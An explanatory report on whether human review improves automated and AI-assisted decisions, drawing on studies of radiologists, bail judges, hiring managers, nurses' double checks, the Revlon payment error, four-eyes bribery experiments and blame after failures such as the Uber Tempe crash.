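The threshold is only an illustration, because the differences in the table are small compared with their statistical uncertainty. It also counts all errors equally. If missing a tumour is much worse than a false alarm, judging first could be worthwhile even with a very accurate AI, provided the person can see the tumours the AI misses. Taib's radiologists often could see them, so mammography is a reasonable candidate for an unaided first look.

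Skill matters for the same reason. In Pesapane's experiment, the least experienced radiologists gave up a correct first reading in 38.3 per cent of the manipulated cases and the most experienced in 28.3 per cent, though each group had only two people. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists also performed better when they received contextual information that the machine lacked, such as a patient's history, so they could add more than a second look at the same image.

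Judging first adds time for little benefit when the machine is rarely wrong or makes errors the person would also make. It also works poorly for tasks where forming a judgement means doing the work. For example, a programmer who had to write down each command before seeing the coding agent's version would gain little from using the agent.

A company can limit the extra work by requiring an unaided judgement only in some cases. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists could start with the findings on which the AI is least certain, though this would miss errors the AI makes with confidence. A random sample of cases would include some of these errors, show how often people and the machine disagree when neither has influenced the other, and give people regular practice at judging alone.

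## Whether human overrides improve decisions

Even a reviewer who reads every case carefully and forms their own opinion can make decisions worse. The reviewer changes the outcome only by overriding the machine's recommendation. In a yes-or-no decision, each override either corrects an error or replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

### The condition for useful overrides

Suppose a machine decides 100 loan applications and gets 90 right. A reviewer corrects 4 of the 10 errors but reverses 8 of the 90 correct decisions.

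| | Machine right | Machine wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Overrides | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Right answers after review | 82 | 4 | 86 |

The reviewer overrides 40 per cent of the system's errors and only 9 per cent of its right answers, which is better than choosing at random. Accuracy still falls from 90 to 86 per cent, because the system gives nine times as many right answers as wrong ones, so the reviewer overrides more right answers than errors.

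Let p be the share of cases the machine gets right, f the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of its right answers that the reviewer reverses. The change in accuracy is

f(1 − p) − sp,

which is positive only if f/s is greater than p/(1 − p). With a machine that is right 60 per cent of the time, the reviewer has to override errors at more than 1.5 times the rate for right answers. At 90 per cent the ratio is 9, and at 98 per cent it is 49. Put more simply, more than half of the overrides have to be right, and in the example only 4 of 12 are.

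Accuracy counts all errors equally. If each of the four errors the review corrected would have done more than twice as much harm as each of the eight it introduced, the review was worthwhile even though accuracy fell.

### Adjusting a forecast

When a system outputs a number, adjusting it helps only if the change is in the right direction and doesn't overshoot too far. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested whether people can do this. In the study, 292 people in Switzerland, just over half of them students at ETH Zurich, predicted how American high school students had ranked in a national maths test. Participants received recommendations from either a statistical model or another person. In one group the recommendation automatically became the participant's prediction, while the other group could change it first.

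The predictions that people could adjust missed the student's true rank by an average of 18.0 percentile points, compared with 17.4 for predictions they couldn't adjust, a small but statistically significant difference. Participants changed 63 per cent of the recommendations, but they changed the worst ones, those at least 26 points off, slightly less often than the rest (60 per cent against 64). When they changed the worst ones, they also moved them less, by an average of 9.6 points compared with 11.3 for the rest.

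Participants saw only the nine facts about each student that the model used, so they had little chance of spotting these errors. A teacher who knew the student might have done better. The experiment is therefore good evidence about reviewers who have only the model's information, but weaker evidence about reviewers who know more.

The option to adjust did make people more willing to use the model. They chose it over the other person 66 per cent of the time when they couldn't change the recommendation, and 7 percentage points more often when they could. This didn't improve accuracy in the experiment, because the researchers had made the two sources equally accurate. But where an algorithm forecasts better than people, a review step that persuades a sceptical office to adopt the algorithm could improve decisions overall, even if the reviewers make each forecast slightly worse.

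### When people add to the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the broadest summary of older experiments. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. A person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the combinations.

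On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. A company can therefore truthfully report that AI has improved its employees' decisions even if the AI would have done better alone.

The average conceals two opposite results. Where the AI was better than people, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. Where people were better, the combination beat both, by 0.46. One research team had produced both results with the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy:

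| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Out of 100 bird photographs, the AI alone got 27 wrong and people working with the AI got only 10 wrong, so people corrected at least 17 of the AI's errors. With the hotel reviews, people introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. This would make human review least useful where the AI has the greatest advantage over people.

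Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference. Training reviewers to interpret a system's output, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act envisages, may therefore not be enough to make their overrides useful.

The results varied widely between experiments, most of which predate today's AI models. As AI improves, people will probably outperform it on fewer tasks, which makes losses like the one with the hotel reviews more likely. In newer work, the 70 American physicians did better with GPT-4's help, but that doesn't by itself show that they did better than GPT-4 would have alone.

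### Judges and bail

In many American courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees an algorithm's estimate of the risk that the person will miss a court date or be arrested again. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

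Judges are difficult to compare with the algorithm because a judge who releases fewer people may see less misconduct without being any better at predicting it. The researchers therefore compared each judge's results with what would have happened if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants, starting with those it rated least risky.

But nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The researchers could estimate this because the court assigned judges to cases roughly at random within each shift. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so the outcomes of their cases show how risky that whole group was. Where no judge had released everyone, the researchers extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100 per cent.

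An estimated 90 per cent of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm at deciding whom to release. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had made the decisions. An estimated 69 per cent of the judges did worse than a random draw would have (standard error 14 percentage points).

The judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those missed a court date or were arrested again. The estimated rate if the judges had released everyone is 14.7 per cent. If that estimate is right, the people they detained were less risky than the people they released, but it is not precise enough to rule out equal risk.

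The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so the difference probably lies in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated events. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became much more likely to detain other defendants whom the algorithm rated low-risk.

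Judges' skill at overriding the algorithm persisted, since their results in the first half of their cases predicted those in the second half. But the estimates for most individual judges were too imprecise for a court to reliably identify the best ones and let only them override the algorithm. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree didn't predict which judges were best, though former police officers were less likely to be among them.

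Judges in this setting had little chance to show what a person can add. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and the hearing itself generally lasted less than five minutes. Accuracy was also unusually easy to define, because the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. In sentencing, however, judges may weigh several aims, so an override that looks like a bad prediction may serve another legitimate purpose.

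Judges also follow or override recommendations for reasons unconnected with accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases with and without recommendations. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. This is consistent with the recommendations making leniency less risky for judges, which could happen without changing their view of the defendant.

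### Managers and hiring tests

Hiring managers can interview applicants, so they usually have more opportunity than bail judges to get information the machine lacks. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies that introduced an online test for a low-skilled service job similar to data entry or call centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could use or ignore the rating. Workers often left within a few months, after weeks of paid training, so the study measured the quality of a hire mainly by how long the person stayed. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about 25 per cent.

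The researchers counted an exception when a manager hired someone over a better-rated applicant in the same pool. They divided the number of exceptions by the maximum possible in that pool, so that managers with few green applicants wouldn't seem more likely to ignore the test. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed for about 6 per cent less time.

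This is a correlation. The data also didn't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would seem to have ignored the test. But the result also held in pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where it was less likely that every green applicant had declined.

A second comparison also suggests that the managers' overrides did not improve hiring. Some applicants whom managers had passed over for lower-rated ones were hired in a later month. Compared with the red applicants hired ahead of them, green applicants stayed about 14 per cent longer and yellow applicants about 12 per cent longer. Green applicants also stayed about 4 per cent longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, but that difference could be due to chance.

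At the six companies with data on hourly output, managers who made more exceptions didn't hire noticeably more productive people, so they don't seem to have been accepting shorter stays in return for higher productivity.

The study compared managers who made more exceptions with managers who made fewer, so it doesn't show that a company would do best by allowing none. Hoffman and colleagues caution that limiting discretion could demoralise managers and would worsen the decisions of those who have useful information. They also expect managers' judgement to be more useful in skilled jobs or teamwork, where a standard test measures less of what matters.

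### Information the machine lacks

A radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues more directly measured the information that people have and a machine lacks. In it, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI used only the X-ray. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test.

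The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined a radiologist's unaided estimate with the AI's would have been more accurate than 86 per cent of them, so the radiologists had useful information to add. Some of it came from the clinical history, which brought their estimates about 4 per cent closer to the specialists' opinion.

The radiologists didn't achieve this gain themselves. Seeing the AI's prediction helped them when it ruled out a condition with high confidence but did harm when it was uncertain.

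Part of the problem was that radiologists counted the same evidence twice. In an invented example, a patient is as likely to have a condition as not, until a shadow on the X-ray raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent. The AI detects the same shadow and gives the same odds, which adds no new information. A radiologist who counts the AI's result as separate evidence multiplies the odds by 3 again, to 9 to 1, and becomes 90 per cent sure.

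The researchers then calculated which cases should go to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist with AI predictions. Most cases were best left to either the AI or a radiologist alone, because radiologists made mistakes when combining the AI's predictions with their own judgment. If they could learn to combine the two correctly, many more cases would go to radiologists with AI help.

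A mandatory human step would not allow the work to be divided in this way, because no person checks the cases the AI decides. There is also little other evidence on how well this division works. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. On average, these combinations did better than people alone or AI alone, but three experiments were too few to rule out chance.

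### Correcting discrimination

Lawmakers also expect reviewers to prevent discrimination, which an overall accuracy figure doesn't measure. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair.

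The applicants were real people who had taken part in an earlier stage. The "job" was adding up numbers, and the "loan" was an investment game in which borrowers decided how much to repay. About a third of the professionals chose without AI. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that didn't use gender or nationality. The rest received recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

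Participants were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. They favoured women when they had no AI, showed no gender preference with the fair AI, and discriminated against women with the generic one. The fair AI did not reduce nationality bias. Overrides partly reflected participants' own preferences for certain kinds of applicant, which influenced their choices about as much with AI as without it.

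The payment scheme may have discouraged participants from correcting the generic AI. They earned more if the applicant they chose performed well, but earned nothing for being fair. Many employees face a similar conflict, though. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants, the professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override.

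The European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second, because it had no group in which the AI decided alone. Even when the AI gave one applicant a much better grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. The final choices were therefore probably less biased against women than the generic AI's own choices would have been. But reviewers who often ignore an AI's grades also weaken the effect of a fair AI.

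In the bail study, Angelova and colleagues compared release rates for white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. About a third of the judges produced a smaller racial gap than the algorithm would have. Judges whose overrides were more accurate also tended to be fairer, so at least in that court, better use of information served both accuracy and fairness.

### Rare and very costly errors

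A reviewer who lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they prevent an occasional disaster. In the loan example, the review added a net four errors per 100 applications. If an ordinary error costs $100, these extra errors cost $40,000 over 10,000 applications, not counting the reviewer's pay. Suppose the machine also makes an average of one $100,000 error per 10,000 applications. A reviewer who catches half of these saves an average of $50,000 over the same number of applications, more than the extra errors cost. A study of 1,000 applications would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including one of these large errors, so it would probably show the harm from the review but not the benefit.

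This argument depends on people being able to recognise very costly errors. Sele and Chugunova's participants corrected large errors less than small ones, but the large errors didn't look unusual, because a wrong forecast of a student's rank is still a plausible number. A million-dollar loan for a bicycle is an obvious mistake. Even an obvious error can get through if the reviewer isn't paying attention, as when the Citigroup trader confirmed an order more than 3,000 times larger than intended. The studies of judges, hiring managers and radiologists measured performance across ordinary cases, so they provide little evidence about how often a careful reviewer would stop an obvious and very costly error.

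## Why adding checkers can weaken checking

Adding a second reviewer, the usual remedy when one misses errors, can weaken checking because people often do less when they know that someone else is checking too. This effect is called diffusion of responsibility. If both reviewers relax enough, they catch fewer errors together than one careful person would. The risk applies to double checks, which require a second person to verify what the first has done, and to similar rules such as the four-eyes principle, for example when a large bank payment needs a second signature.

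### The arithmetic of a second checker

Suppose one checker catches 90 per cent of errors. A second checker who works just as hard, and whose misses are unrelated to the first's, catches 90 per cent of the errors that remain. Together they catch

1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99, or 99 per cent.

Now suppose that each relaxes because of the other and catches only 65 per cent. The pair then catches

1 − 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.8775, or 87.75 per cent,

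which is worse than one careful person and takes two people's time. The break-even point is about 68 per cent each, so people have to relax a lot before the second checker does harm. A smaller decline still wastes part of the benefit. At 80 per cent each, the pair catches 96 per cent of errors instead of 99.

A second checker can also cause more good actions to be blocked by mistake. If either checker can block an action, and each independently blocks 5 per cent of good ones, together they block 9.75 per cent.

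In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured how much people relax their checking when they think someone else is checking too. Thirty-six people, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. One of their three tasks was to verify an automated system's diagnoses by opening the raw readings. Half worked alone. The researchers told the other half that a partner at the next workstation was verifying the same diagnoses, and that only the team's result would count.

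Of 144 diagnoses, people working alone fully checked an average of 112, while those with a partner each checked an average of 85. Together, the two partners covered 125, not significantly more than one person alone. If they had checked independently and as often as people working alone, they would have covered about 137. People with a partner also checked slightly less as the session went on, while those working alone checked slightly more. Both groups reported similar motivation, so people may not notice that they are putting in less effort.

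The experiment was small, so it may have missed a real benefit from the second person. The automated system never failed, so the researchers counted checks rather than errors caught. The partners may also have spent the time they saved on their other tasks. Unlike these participants, who could skip a diagnosis, a reviewer at an approval gate can't skip a request, but can still approve it without reading it.

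### When both checkers make the same mistake

The 99 per cent figure also assumes that the second checker catches 90 per cent of the errors the first one missed. Those errors are often the hardest to see. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, the testers refused 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands overall but only about 5 per cent of those that the AI check had missed. If the second checker catches only half of the errors that get past the first, the pair catches 95 per cent. If both rely on a screen that leaves out a vital fact, the second may catch none, and the pair then does no better than one person, even if both work just as hard.

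Checkers can also make the same mistake because one knows the other's answer. A person who hears "that's 5 millilitres, isn't it?" may read the label expecting to see a 5. The radiologists in earlier experiments similarly followed an AI's wrong rating.

### Sagan's warning about redundancy

Engineers often make systems more reliable through redundancy, adding spare components in case one fails. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American nuclear sites rushed to apply the same idea to people by deploying more guards. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure and described three ways this could happen.

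One reason is common-mode error, a single fault that makes all the components fail. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints Sagan's example of a jet whose engines, when they fail, destroy all the others 40 per cent of the time, perhaps by starting a fire. If each engine has a 10 per cent chance of failing, an invented figure far above the real one, an aircraft with one engine has a 10 per cent chance of losing all power. A second engine lowers that chance to 8.2 per cent, but a third raises it to 11.5 per cent, because the added risk of one engine destroying the others outweighs the benefit of another spare.

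Adding a guard can weaken security because the new recruit may secretly work for the attackers. An additional payment approver adds little of this risk if they can only refuse payments. The risk is greater if they can also change a payment or release it alone, because a thief who takes over their account could then do the same.

Sagan's name for the diffusion of responsibility among guards is social shirking. He modelled it with a guard who is 75 per cent effective alone and loses 15 percentage points for each colleague added. In a reply, Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, changed one assumption, so that each added colleague multiplies a guard's effectiveness by 0.85 instead. Combining the guards in the same way as the checkers above gives these results:

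| Guards | Effectiveness of the whole force, Sagan's assumption | Bunn's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

A second guard helps under both assumptions. The assumptions differ on what happens in larger groups, and Bunn pointed out that there was no public data to decide between them. He thought his version was more plausible because many sites employ large numbers of guards, so people with experience evidently don't expect large groups to become useless. This is weak evidence, since managers could be wrong.

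The remaining problem Sagan describes is overcompensation, where people take more risks because they feel protected. His main example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Managers at the rocket's manufacturer dropped their support for postponing the launch after a NASA official reminded them that each joint had a backup seal. The cold weakened both seals. Other accounts place more emphasis on pressure to launch, or on rules that had led NASA to accept growing risks. In software, programmers might similarly test their code less because a colleague will review it.

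Bunn also thought extra guards could help in some ways. Guards who expect to lose a fight may run away, so reinforcements can make each of them more effective. A larger force can also post two people wherever one traitor could cause a catastrophe. He recommended using mock attacks to measure how the size of a force affects its performance.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, used a computer simulation to test the three ways adding guards might weaken security. Common-mode error made security worse as managers hired more guards, unless the managers also got better at supervising them. Shirking alone wasted effort but didn't make hiring backfire in the long run, though it worsened common-mode error. Overcompensation alone didn't backfire either, but it led managers to take on more risky work until the guards were only just sufficient.

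The result on shirking depends on the assumption that a guard's effectiveness never falls below 55 per cent, however many colleagues there are, so enough hiring must eventually make the force stronger. But in an earlier version that lists its equations, Ghaffarzadegan assumed that effectiveness drops to 70 per cent when a site has 20 per cent more guards than it normally needs. At a site that needs ten guards, twelve would do the work of 8.4, and twenty would do the work of eleven. A small increase could therefore leave a site worse off even in this model.

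*Redundancy and Reliability*, a short mathematical paper, shows that when people choose their own effort, everyone works less hard after a new member joins. Whether the group still becomes more reliable depends on how much trouble each person saves by relaxing slightly. If they save a lot, they have little reason to relax further, and the group can become more reliable.

According to Ghaffarzadegan's summary of other replies, Yellman thought Sagan overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy, while Apostolakis doubted that guards are redundant at all, since one guard can't necessarily do the whole job. Apostolakis's objection applies less to double checks, because one nurse can verify a dose alone. A second nurse may therefore feel unnecessary.

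### Nurses' double checks

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook and colleagues, 2020) examined this practice on nine wards of a children's hospital. Observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose compared the observations with patients' records to find errors.

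Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. The observers called a check independent if the second nurse worked without hints from the first, and primed if the first nurse shared information that could influence the second.

| What the nurses did when a double check was mandatory | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed double check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
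| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

The nurses therefore almost always double-checked as the rule required, but they hardly ever checked independently, as the arithmetic assumes. Double-checking had no significant association with errors for these doses (odds ratio 0.89, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). The interval is wide enough to include a useful benefit or a moderate harm, partly because so few doses went without a double check. The study also had too few independent checks, only 36, to show how well they work.

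When double-checking was optional, nurses double-checked 416 of 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower for those doses. Nurses may have put more thought into checks they chose to make. But more careful nurses may also have been more likely to double-check, in which case the checks themselves explain less of the difference.

Interviews and observations in other children's wards help explain why the checks are so rarely independent. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* reports that nurses used primed checks to satisfy a two-signature requirement when they were short of staff and time. They also saw little point in recalculating the dose of a familiar medicine for a familiar patient. One nurse said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". An unchanged dose usually is still right, and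 the same reasoning leads people to approve a coding agent's command without reading it after they have approved dozens of others.

A check can also fail when nurses look at the right step. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double check. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the two nurses discussed the incorrect step and approved it. Resuscitations are rushed, so two nurses on a quiet ward might do better.

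Some evidence favours the double check. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines when two nurses checked and 2.98 when one did. In Westbrook's hospital, each double check averaged 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. If these error rates and this checking time applied to the same hospital, nurses would spend about 124 hours double-checking to avoid one error. That could be a good use of time for a chemotherapy drug that can kill, but it is hard to justify for a mild painkiller.

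Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) concluded in their review, *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, that there is still too little good evidence to say whether double checks reduce errors or harm. Studies often count a second signature as a double check without recording whether the second nurse worked independently. They also mention that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work, so a second checker can notice a problem and still let it through.

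### The Revlon payment

In August 2020, three people at Citibank and a contracting firm it used approved a payment that sent out nearly $900 million by mistake. None of them caught the error because all three held the same wrong belief about the bank's software. Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, described these events in his findings after a trial.

Citibank handled the payments on a large loan to Revlon, a cosmetics company. On 11 August it meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. Some of them were exchanging their share of the loan for a new one, so the bank also had to update its record of who was owed what.

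1. The easiest way to do this in the bank's software, Flexcube, was to enter the whole loan as if Revlon were repaying it. This would trigger the interest payments. The staff then had to direct the principal, the borrowed sum itself, to an internal "wash account" so that it stayed in the bank.
2. Flexcube would send the principal to the lenders unless the user entered the wash account in three fields, labelled "front", "fund" and "principal". The bank's manual said that all three were necessary.
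3. An employee of the contractor Wipro in India filled in only the "principal" field.
4. A second Wipro employee checked the entry and passed it.
5. A senior Citibank manager in Delaware approved it too, and wrote that the principal was going to the wash account.
6. Flexcube displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but not how much. The interest was supposed to leave, so the warning looked normal and the staff continued.
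7. Citibank sent the lenders the full principal along with the interest, using its own money. Staff discovered the mistake the next day and at first thought that the software had malfunctioned.

If three checkers each miss one error in ten, and their misses are unrelated, only one error in 1,000 gets past them all. That calculation is reasonable for a mistyped account number, but not for a rule that none of the three understood. Someone who wrongly believes that filling in one field is enough will approve the entry however carefully they read it, so a fourth checker with the same belief would not have caught the error.

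Relaxed effort may also have played a part, since any of the three could have consulted the manual. But the findings are enough to explain what happened without it, because the approvers looked at the right field and drew the same wrong conclusion.

A clerk who knew only that $7.8 million should leave the bank, and who saw the outgoing total before its release, would have been much more likely to stop the payment. But people may still go ahead when a total is obviously wrong, as Citigroup's 2022 trading error showed.

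Some lenders returned the money, but ten investment firms kept about $500 million, and Furman ruled in 2021 that they could. An appeals court reversed this in September 2022. One reason, according to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022), was that there were enough red flags to put the lenders on notice of a mistake, including that Revlon's debt was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar. Citibank settled with the last ten lenders that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*. Dickinson Law also mentions five publicly reported mistaken transfers since 2014, each worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

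### Two officials and a bribe

Organisations also use the four-eyes principle against dishonesty, on the theory that two people are harder to bribe than one. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested this with 192 participants in Munich.

In each round, a participant playing a firm could send a bribe, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted it could do the firm a favour or keep the money and do nothing. The favour cost the official 4 units and earned the firm 16, but took 24 from other participants or from a donation to charity. A purely selfish official playing once would take the bribe and do nothing. But the same people played together for ten rounds, so an official who did the favour could expect more bribes.

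In some sessions, two officials had to decide jointly. If they disagreed twice, they could exchange messages for a minute, and if they still disagreed, the honest choice took effect. Each official could therefore veto a corrupt choice, which should have reduced corruption if they had decided independently. Instead, bribes succeeded more often with two officials than with one. They succeeded in 25 per cent of possible deals with one official, 47 per cent with two who each received the full tripled sum, and 42 per cent with two who had to split the money.

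Schikora's explanation, based partly on the messages, is that pairs of officials were better than single officials at working out how to increase their own earnings. Pairs saw more quickly that returning favours would keep the bribes coming, and arguments about profit crowded out concern for the people who lost money.

Other experiments had different results. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, applied the principle to the people paying bribes. Requiring two bribers instead of one made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated.

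Communication may account for some of the disagreement. In a student's seminar paper, *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, Horten (2018) put officials in pairs and let only some pairs chat before deciding whether to accept a bribe. Each official accepted about half the bribes either way. Without a chat, both accepted 25 per cent of the time, as expected if they decided independently. With a chat, both accepted 41 per cent of the time. Talking didn't make individual officials noticeably more corrupt, but it made them more likely to agree with each other, so one blocked the other less often. The participants played for snacks, so the result is more an illustration than strong evidence.

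These games also leave out much of what a second signature is for. In Schikora's experiment, an honest official could block a deal but couldn't report the other official, and nobody risked their job. The results give reason to doubt that two signatures prevent corruption, particularly where the same two colleagues always sign together, but they don't show that offices with the rule are more corrupt.

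### What makes a second check work

Most of these failures happen because the second checker knows too much about the first checker's answer or has too little information that the first checker lacked. In an independent check of a child's medicine, the second nurse calculates the dose from the prescription and the child's weight, and writes it down before hearing the first nurse's figure. Zhao and colleagues recommend that hospital policies define what makes a check independent, require independent checks only in higher-risk situations, and provide enough staff to do them.

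Where the EU's AI Act requires two people to separately confirm a biometric match, seeing that the first has already confirmed it can influence the second person's judgment. Software can prevent this by hiding each answer until both people have recorded one. They can then still benefit from discussing any disagreement.

Independent answers still help little if both people rely on the same faulty information, as at Citibank. If a coding agent asks to delete a database, one reviewer could examine the command while another confirms that a recent backup exists and can be restored. If the first reviewer misunderstood the command, that wouldn't affect the check on the backup. For the same reason, a second copy of the same AI model is a weaker check than a different model, or a simple program that compares the number of records to be deleted with a limit.

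Splitting the check this way also makes one named reviewer responsible for each part, so neither can assume that the other has dealt with it. The chemical plant experiment gives some support for this, because the people who checked most were those who believed that nobody else would. The partners in that experiment made about 169 checks between them, 44 of which repeated a check the other had made. Giving each partner sole charge of half the diagnoses would have avoided this repetition. But if they had checked at the same rate as the people who worked alone, the two would have covered about 112 diagnoses instead of 125, and nobody would have been there to catch a mistake in a check itself.

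## Who is blamed when an approved decision goes wrong

Giving each check to one named reviewer also settles in advance who will take the blame if the check fails, even if that reviewer could have done little to prevent the failure. A human step can separate three things that usually go together:

- control, meaning how far the person's actions could have changed the outcome
- felt responsibility, meaning how far the person believes the outcome was theirs to prevent
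- blame, meaning how far other people, including courts, hold the person to account

Suppose a benefits officer has 30 seconds to confirm each decision a program makes and can't see the records behind it. If the program wrongly stops a family's payments, the officer will have signed a decision they had almost no control over and may feel little responsibility for.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame despite having had limited control over the failure, while the technology keeps its reputation.

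One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, but the reactor was losing coolant. The control room had no direct indicator of a critical water level, and the reading they used instead was misleading. Managers had also put up with a clogging pipe for weeks. Within two weeks of the accident, a newspaper blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

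Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the nose when they needed to lower it. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. According to Elish, certification rules treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then fails, the pilot is the only part of the system left to blame.

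Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes in both cases. She objects that public accounts focus on the last people who could have acted and neglect those who designed the instruments or put off the repairs. The last people to act often have the least time and the poorest information.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because a software error made it indicate that it had not delivered the dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians had no way of knowing about the error, and that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators are more likely to take the blame when they seem to have had a chance to act and the accident makes the news before anyone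 understands it. Elish chose her cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often operators are blamed.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. She was monitoring the car generally rather than approving each action before it happened, but the case shows in unusual detail how the person blamed can differ from whoever was in control.

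The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The software switched between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", and still predicted no collision |
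| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It could no longer steer around her, and a one-second suppression of braking began |
| 0.2 | The suppression ended, and the car sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez began to steer away, with the car travelling at 39 mph |

Uber had not programmed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't detect that she was walking into the car's path.

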